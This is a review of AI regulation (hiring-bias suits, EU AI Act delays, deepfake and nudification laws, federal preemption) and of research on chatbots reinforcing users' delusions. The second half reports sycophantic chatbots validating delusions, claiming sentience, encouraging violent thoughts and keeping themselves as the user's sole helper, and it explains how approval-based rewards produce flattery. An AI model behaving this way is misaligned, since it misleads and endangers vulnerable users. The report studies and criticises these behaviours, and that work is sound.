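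The most important lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies entirely on older law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs after he applied through Workday's software. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024 a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but a group of applicants can demand the company's records and look for a pattern.

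The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and the federal employment regulator later decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The order didn't abolish the legal claim, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and only Congress can remove it. Workers can still sue and states can still enforce their own laws, but workers have mainly lost the help of a federal agency that can investigate employers.

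### The EU's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the world's most detailed duties on bias. It classes systems as high-risk if they help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or welfare, or if police use them for certain purposes. Campaigners for these rules often cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

The maker of a high-risk system will have to assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The maker will also have to show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. An organisation that uses the system will have to assign trained staff to supervise it and, if it is a public body, assess the system's effect on people's rights. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests that supervision in real use may matter more than checks before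 release.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that build high-risk AI into products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards for compliance weren't ready. This was a good reason, since companies can't easily prove that they meet unfinished standards. But the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly, so the delay will leave more systems exempt even after the duties begin.

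### Election deepfakes in court

More than two dozen US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, mostly because legislators feared what AI might do to a campaign rather than because it had changed the result of one. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass "strict scrutiny", which means the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary.

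California passed two of these laws in 2024. AB 2839 banned materially deceptive images, audio and video that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, and let anyone who received such content sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. He struck the law down because it covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and because it gave candidates and broadcasters more freedom than other people.

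California compared its law to defamation and fraud laws, which the Constitution allows. Mendez replied that AB 2839 covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whereas a fraud case requires that someone relied on the falsehood and suffered an injury. "Deepfakes and artificially manipulated media arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity," he wrote (The Washington Times, 2025), but he thought the state could not solve the problem by censorship.

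The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez blocked it on different grounds. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) held that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what users post. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where X Corp. defends the outcome in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*.

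Hawaii tried criminal penalties for political deepfakes, with an exception for media that carried a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". A label that large would have ruined the joke. In its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for O'Brien and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law, as Calvert (2026) describes in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*.

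In Montana, a political committee mailed flyers with pride flags and preferred pronouns added to photographs of candidates. A federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the state's deepfake law probably violated the First Amendment. Here too, the judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer (AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*), so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

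Better evidence that deepfakes change votes would probably not have saved these laws. The judges in California and Montana already accepted that the danger was serious enough to act on, but they objected that the laws covered too much speech, including fakes that had hurt nobody. A state could limit its law to fakes that harmed someone, but it would then have to prove in each case that a fake had changed votes, which political scientists can't yet do.

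Older laws work where they address something other than false content. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. But a jury there acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

European law leaves governments more room to restrict false content, but the AI Act mostly relies on labels. Since August 2026, makers of AI image, audio, video and text generators have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, although the Omnibus gave existing generators a few more months. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally has to disclose that it is artificial, though satirists may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. These duties will help where publishers are honest or platforms check for the marks, but they will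 do little to stop an anonymous propagandist who removes the marks or uses a generator that never added them.

### Fake sexual images

The US Congress has rarely agreed on AI, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously. Teenage girls had campaigned for it after classmates made fake nude pictures of them. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise platforms that don't.

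This law avoids most of the election laws' problems. The victim can identify herself, and the picture injures her even if everyone knows it is fake. No one has to estimate its effect on millions of voters. Free-speech groups still worry that platforms will remove lawful pictures because checking each request within 48 hours is hard, and the Act does little to discourage false requests.

The EU has gone further and banned the tools. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person look naked, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. The same amendment postponed the duties on bias but brought in the ban within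 about four months.

A similar ban in Minnesota has had less success. The law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids website operators and software developers to let users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a picture. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts too much speech. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported the company.

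A district judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification", mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*), but did not consider whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

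The harm is the same in all three places, so evidence of harm can't explain why the results differ. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish a picture of a real victim. Minnesota's law applies to the software's maker as soon as a user can create such a picture, whether or not anyone else sees it. Minnesota's approach would prevent more harm, because a picture may spread around a school before it is removed, but it is also easier to attack as a restriction on lawful uses.

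### The federal attempt to override state laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration say that fifty different sets of state rules would slow down American AI. They want federal law to preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

In December 2025 President Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome laws, and asked federal agencies to look for other ways to override them. It also called for a federal statute that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Colorado case appears to have been the government's first attempt to invalidate a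 state AI law under the order.

A president can't cancel a state law by order. A court has to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or an agency has to override it using powers that Congress has granted. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has made this argument against every federal move since the order. The administration still went ahead in July 2026 with a proposal against state laws that it considers ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that the proposal singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

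The most serious recent bill is a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as targeting laws on AI development. It might therefore override duties on companies that build models but spare laws on how employers use AI, like Illinois'. Much would depend on how courts distinguished development from use.

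Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws by early December 2026, so those laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. The president could still veto a standard he thought too strict.

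### Why some rules lasted

The strength of the evidence explains little about how these rules have fared. Bias is well documented, but Colorado repealed the rules that would have required routine measurement of it, and the EU postponed its own.

Politics explains more. Both laws imposed detailed new duties and gave companies about two years to prepare, during which they could also lobby. The companies knew what compliance would cost. Victims of bias had no reason to write to a legislator because they didn't know they had been harmed, which also keeps them out of court. But a girl whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her knows what happened, and legislators found it hard to vote against protecting her.

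Rules built on existing discrimination law have also lasted better. Employers in Illinois already had to avoid discriminating, so the amendment gave them less to oppose, and the state already had an agency to hear complaints. But nobody has yet shown that Illinois employers discriminate less than they did in 2025.

New York's law has lasted longest and is the closest to the kind of rule that Casper and colleagues recommend, one that is low-cost and produces evidence. It produced only 18 audits from 391 employers because an employer that published no audit could always have been one that didn't use a tool the law covers. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year that either attaches an audit or declares that it uses no such tool. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law, and a single former recruiter could expose one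 that lied.

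## How a chatbot can strengthen a delusion

A chatbot-reinforced delusion is harder to measure than bias because it develops in one person's private conversations, over hundreds of messages that may each look harmless. Researchers have mostly studied it indirectly, with mathematical models, scripted conversations and experiments on healthy volunteers.

### The loop

A man who thinks his neighbours are watching him might ask a chatbot whether it is odd that a neighbour's car often leaves when he does. A sycophantic chatbot tells him that his unease makes sense, then explains how someone could learn his routine. Over the next week he looks for signs of this and finds what look like some, because neighbours come and go anyway. When he returns to the chatbot, he now asks why they are watching him, and any direct answer assumes that they are.

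The way chatbots work helps a delusion persist. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, or as much of it as the model can process at once. After 200 messages about surveillance, a likely continuation is more about surveillance. Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves notes about the user and adds them to later conversations. If the notes include the user's theory, the chatbot starts each new conversation with it, whereas a friend hearing the theory for the first time might be startled.

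Researchers use "sycophancy" for several different parts of this loop. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, lists validating a belief, elaborating it, effusiveness and emotional mirroring. A company could train away the effusiveness but leave the elaboration, which may do more damage because it gives the user new material. Real chat logs contain all four behaviors, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits the logs better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

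### Training on approval

Sycophancy comes largely from the second stage of training, which rewards answers that people prefer. Companies can also use feedback from the public, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Someone who has just read that his business plan is brilliant may well click it, and he won't come back to change his rating if the business later fails.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

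The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and other features. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the new reward weakened the influence of the existing ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the older rewards favour an honest answer over a flattering one by 2 points, and users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 3. If clicks make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 1.6 to 0.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1. The flattering answer wins once clicks make up more than 40% of the reward, even if nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to flatter users.

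OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style and had not mentioned sycophancy. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trials liked it, so the company released it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

The episode supports the premise that this kind of harm comes from choices the makers control, because OpenAI chose the reward, had some warning from its testers and could reverse the update within days. It doesn't show that the update gave anyone a delusion.

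### A rational user who goes wrong

Even people who are neither gullible nor ill may get caught in such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by simulating a user who reasons perfectly. An ideal Bayesian updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, according to how likely the evidence would be if each possibility were true.

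The simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true. In the researchers' example, vaccines are either safe, which is the truth, or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which may support either claim.
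3. The chatbot reports on one of them. With probability π it responds sycophantically, giving whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the report is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, ranges from 0 for a chatbot that is always impartial to 1 for one that always flatters. The chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either claim. In the basic version, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

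Each fact supports the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. If vaccines really were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed. The user therefore thinks that a report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, and she updates her odds accordingly:

new odds of the false belief = old odds × (3/5)/(2/5) = old odds × 1.5

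A report of safety divides the odds by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears 12 more reports of danger than of safety, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, a probability of 99.2%. A difference of 11 would leave her at 98.9%, just short of the 99% that the researchers count as a "catastrophic" spiral.

They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), hardly any users became 99% sure of the false belief. The share was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached half at π = 1, when the chatbot built on whichever opinion the user stated first. A chatbot that made up random reports, without trying to agree with the user, misled fewer users at every rate above zero, so agreement did harm beyond that caused by false information alone.

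The loop works because a user who leans towards the false belief states it more often and so receives more support for it. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of π between 50% and 70% as a rough guide to real chatbots. Those measurements used medical and mathematical questions, so the rate could be quite different in a conversation about the neighbours.

### True facts and forewarned users

A second set of simulations tested one remedy, stopping chatbots from making things up. The sycophantic chatbot could choose only between the two true facts it had drawn. Fewer users spiralled, but the share was still significantly above the impartial baseline, even at π = 0.1.

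In the model, only 40% of the facts support the false belief, but the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If a user states the false belief 100 times, a fully sycophantic chatbot can truthfully support it about 64 times and has to contradict it about 36 times, leaving 28 net confirmations, more than the 12 she needs. An impartial chatbot would support the belief about 40 times and contradict it about 60.

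Another remedy is to warn people. The researchers gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot works except for the value of π, which she had to infer from its replies. Spirals became much rarer but stayed significantly above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards, because the chatbot agreed so often that the user could tell what it was doing.

Combining the two remedies did not eliminate the problem either. When the user was forewarned, the chatbot limited to true facts caused more spirals than the one that could invent facts, probably because selective truth is harder to notice. Chandra and colleagues compare this with a prosecutor who can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the strategy. They also cite press reports of two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

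### What the model leaves out

The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or illness. They can't be used to estimate how often one happens to real people, because the researchers chose plausible numbers instead of estimating them from conversations.

The even starting odds matter a lot. A user who starts with 1% confidence in the false belief needs 23 net confirmations to pass 99%, which is possible in 100 rounds. But at first she would state that belief only about once in 100 times, and a sycophantic chatbot would confirm the truth the rest of the time. The model is therefore better at explaining how a serious doubt becomes a conviction than how a wild idea begins.

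In the model, the user also hears from nobody except the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but a less logical person who talks to a sceptical relative might resist better. The model is a much closer fit for someone who has stopped talking to family and friends.

The simulated user also doesn't have a delusion in the usual sense, because twelve net contradictions would take her from 99.2% back to even odds. Something else, such as mania, lack of sleep or an existing psychotic illness, has to explain why a real person stops responding to evidence. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) gets somewhat closer by adding the user's own biases and love of flattery. Opinion can then settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional, though this too is a mathematical account of what could happen.

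### Tests with scripted users

Researchers can also send real chatbots messages from an imaginary person who is becoming delusional. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 such conversations of 12 messages each. The user first seems lonely or curious, then starts to see patterns, becomes certain of a delusional belief, and finally proposes to act on it. Half the scripts state the delusion and the dangerous plan openly, and the other half disguise them as ordinary requests.

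The researchers ran the scripts on eight models and had another model score the replies. The average score was 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it). Claude Sonnet 4 did best at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was worst at 1.34. The models suggested professional or other support in only 37% of the replies where the researchers looked for it, and in about 40% of the conversations they never suggested it. The models did significantly worse when the script disguised the danger.

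A scripted patient may not talk like a real one. For Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm supplied their real conversations. The researchers picked 589 stretches, typically about 20 messages long, and asked newer models to answer each of the user's messages in place of the original chatbot. Another model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user. These are some of the results:

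| Source of replies | Delusional behaviours | Relationship behaviours | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, retested | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The researchers had picked these stretches of conversation because the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. The retested GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline than those replies. Even against that baseline, GPT-5.4 cut delusional behaviours by more than two-thirds. OpenAI's newer models had clearly improved, but in general newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The small Qwen3.5-9B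 rarely showed delusional behaviours but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Chatbots behaved worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Adding 100 messages raised delusional behaviours by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. A safety test that uses one short conversation therefore tends to make a chatbot look safer than it is.

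Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, looked at timing. In late 2025 they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The imaginary user begins with stress at work and a question about data tracking. By the second week he wonders whether algorithms are influencing his friends and family, and he later becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the messages as a possible mental health problem. The researchers found four harmful trajectories:

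| Trajectory | Models | First recognised the problem | Days on which it advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the user as ill too early and withdraws | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Recognises the problem but keeps itself as the helper | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Recognises the problem late and unsteadily | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
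| Helps to build the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |

The researchers did not list Claude Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 under any of the four. These models identified the problem on days 5 and 6 and advised a break on most days.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't obviously wrong to advise the user to leave so soon. By day 3 he had slept badly because he kept thinking that someone was watching him through his devices, and a prompt referral could be the best thing a chatbot can offer someone in the early stages of psychosis. Sterna and colleagues argue that advising him to leave then wasted a chance to calm him and test his beliefs against reality. A healthy person with the same worry might also find a referral insulting. The study can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm, because every model received the same script.

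Results for Claude Sonnet 4 also differed sharply between the two scripted studies. It had the best score on Au Yeung and colleagues' test, but it never recognised the slower decline in the 30-day script. One likely reason is that an abrupt delusion is easier to spot than one that grows out of reasonable questions about privacy. A good score on a single test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

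### What a script cannot show

A scripted user gets worse whatever the chatbot writes. The message for day 6 is equally paranoid whether the model's answer on day 5 was excellent or terrible. These tests can therefore measure how a chatbot responds to a delusion, but not how its answers affect the delusion.

Replaying real conversations doesn't solve this, because the user's next message still responds to the original chatbot. It also starts the new model partway through a conversation that an older one may already have spoiled, and that the new one might have handled better from the start. On the other hand, Moore and colleagues tested the models without memory features, and those features could make real products worse.

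Some researchers test chatbots by having a second language model play the user and react to the chatbot's replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes one such test, Spiral-Bench, which runs 20-turn conversations from 30 opening prompts. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) notes that the simulated user is "open-minded, curious, and suggestible", so the test can't measure how suggestible real users are.

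DelusionEval's scoring is also imperfect, since the model that judged the replies used a method that had agreed with human judgements 77.9% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish GPT-5.4 from Grok 4.20, but small differences between models may mean little.

### Experiments on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 volunteers to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed the volunteer another example.

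When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the ordinary chatbot, about the same as with a chatbot told to choose examples that fitted the person's guess. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 with random examples. Every example obeyed the rule, so the chatbot misled people without showing them anything false, much as Chandra and colleagues' model predicts. However, the puzzle was abstract, and people had no reason to care about a particular answer.

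Political opinions are closer to real beliefs. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, describes three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. If so, a less gushing chatbot could be just as misleading.

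The best-known experiments concern quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of cases when given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments with imaginary conflicts, the effects were larger and did not depend on whether the replies sounded warm or whether people thought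 a human had written them. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that the sycophantic chatbot may have had these effects because it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

These results are solid evidence that the two chatbots affected people differently. But because every participant talked to a chatbot, the results can't show whether the flattering one made people more stubborn or the other made them more conciliatory.

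Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group, and their results are the best evidence against the theory. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who used it ended up less extreme, and the gap between those who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

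This is likely because the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered, which outweighed the flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank, but it still did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore pushes in the direction that Chandra and colleagues describe, but in ordinary decisions useful information seems to have a stronger opposite effect. Information may help less with a private suspicion about the neighbours, because the chatbot has no facts about it beyond what the user has said.

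A single conversation can't show whether small effects add up. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week study, the longest of the five in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but they were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and their certainty didn't grow over time. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

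This counts against the idea that flattery steadily makes everyone more certain. But the researchers cleared the chatbot's history after every conversation, and that history may help a delusion persist.

Experimental results seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests an explanation. On a five-point scale for respect, people rated an objective chatbot 3.66 and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47, but their ratings of an ordinary chatbot and the sycophantic ones did not clearly differ. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, companies have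 little reason to add flattery but risk losing customers if they remove it, so competition alone probably won't fix the problem.

None of these experiments tried to produce a delusion, and no ethics board should let researchers assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot designed to agree with them. Researchers may also learn little about a rare reaction from average effects on volunteers. If sycophancy caused a delusion in one user in 10,000 (a hypothetical rate), a trial of 1,364 people would probably contain no cases. At the same rate, there would be 90,000 cases among the 900 million people who were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026.

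## How many people are affected, and whether the chatbot is the cause

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people have developed a chatbot-reinforced delusion. Researchers have instead counted related things, such as how many ChatGPT users write messages that suggest psychosis. Psychosis means losing touch with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations. Some counts also include mania, a period of abnormally high energy and little sleep that can involve delusions.

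### Cases in the press and the clinic

The public first heard of these delusions from people who told journalists about them. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, about ChatGPT users' delusions, opens with the story of Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles. In April 2025 she went to a beach for a date with a fellow writer named Aven, who never came. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them, had collected several hundred accounts by 2026.

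Accounts like these show that such delusions happen, and a saved conversation can prove what the chatbot wrote. But the group's total can't be turned into a rate, because it leaves out people who never heard of the group or still believe the delusion, and it may include people whose illness had little to do with a chatbot.

Doctors' case reports are better evidence because a clinician has examined the patient and taken a history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. She had missed a lot of sleep while on call, and was taking a stimulant for attention deficit disorder and an antidepressant. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of him. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but during another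 sleepless night it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

Three months later the delusion returned. Ms. A had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues think the chatbot helped form her first delusion but acknowledge that the second arose largely without its encouragement. Her relapse suggests that her other risk factors mattered a lot. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who did not treat her, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

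Other case reports also make it hard to tell whether the chatbot was the cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his mania. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She started messaging it three months before she reached hospital and sent thousands of messages, but she arrived with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so her doctors also had to look for a physical illness.

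In a fourth case, the psychosis clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered treatment. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after that.

### Nineteen people's conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages between 19 people and their chatbots. They drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a delusional statement or a claim that the chatbot has feelings. They then used a language model to apply the codes to every message.

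Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of those cases.

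These figures describe only the 19 people in the study. Moore and colleagues found them through a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, through the Human Line Project and through journalists. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of a delusion, so the figures don't show that 15.5% of other people's messages are delusional. The researchers had no official diagnoses of the participants.

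The coding was also imperfect. Researchers measure agreement between coders with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among three people coding the same messages, and 0.566 between the model and their majority. That is good enough for broad patterns, but rarer behaviours are harder to code. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the model's agreement with people was 0.08, hardly better than chance.

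*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the same 19 people's logs to examine how users and chatbots influenced each other. The paper estimates that a delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The most persistent influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, since it tended to continue whatever it had already written.

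This analysis relies on timing. If a chatbot's delusional messages help predict whether the user's next message will be delusional, even after accounting for what the user had already written, the chatbot may be influencing the user. But a man who is becoming manic might write something slightly odd that the coders mark as normal. The chatbot expands it into a full-blown theory, and an hour later he states the theory himself. The chatbot's message would predict his even if he would have reached the theory on his own. The paper accepts that this kind of evidence can't prove cause.

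### Two searches of hospital records

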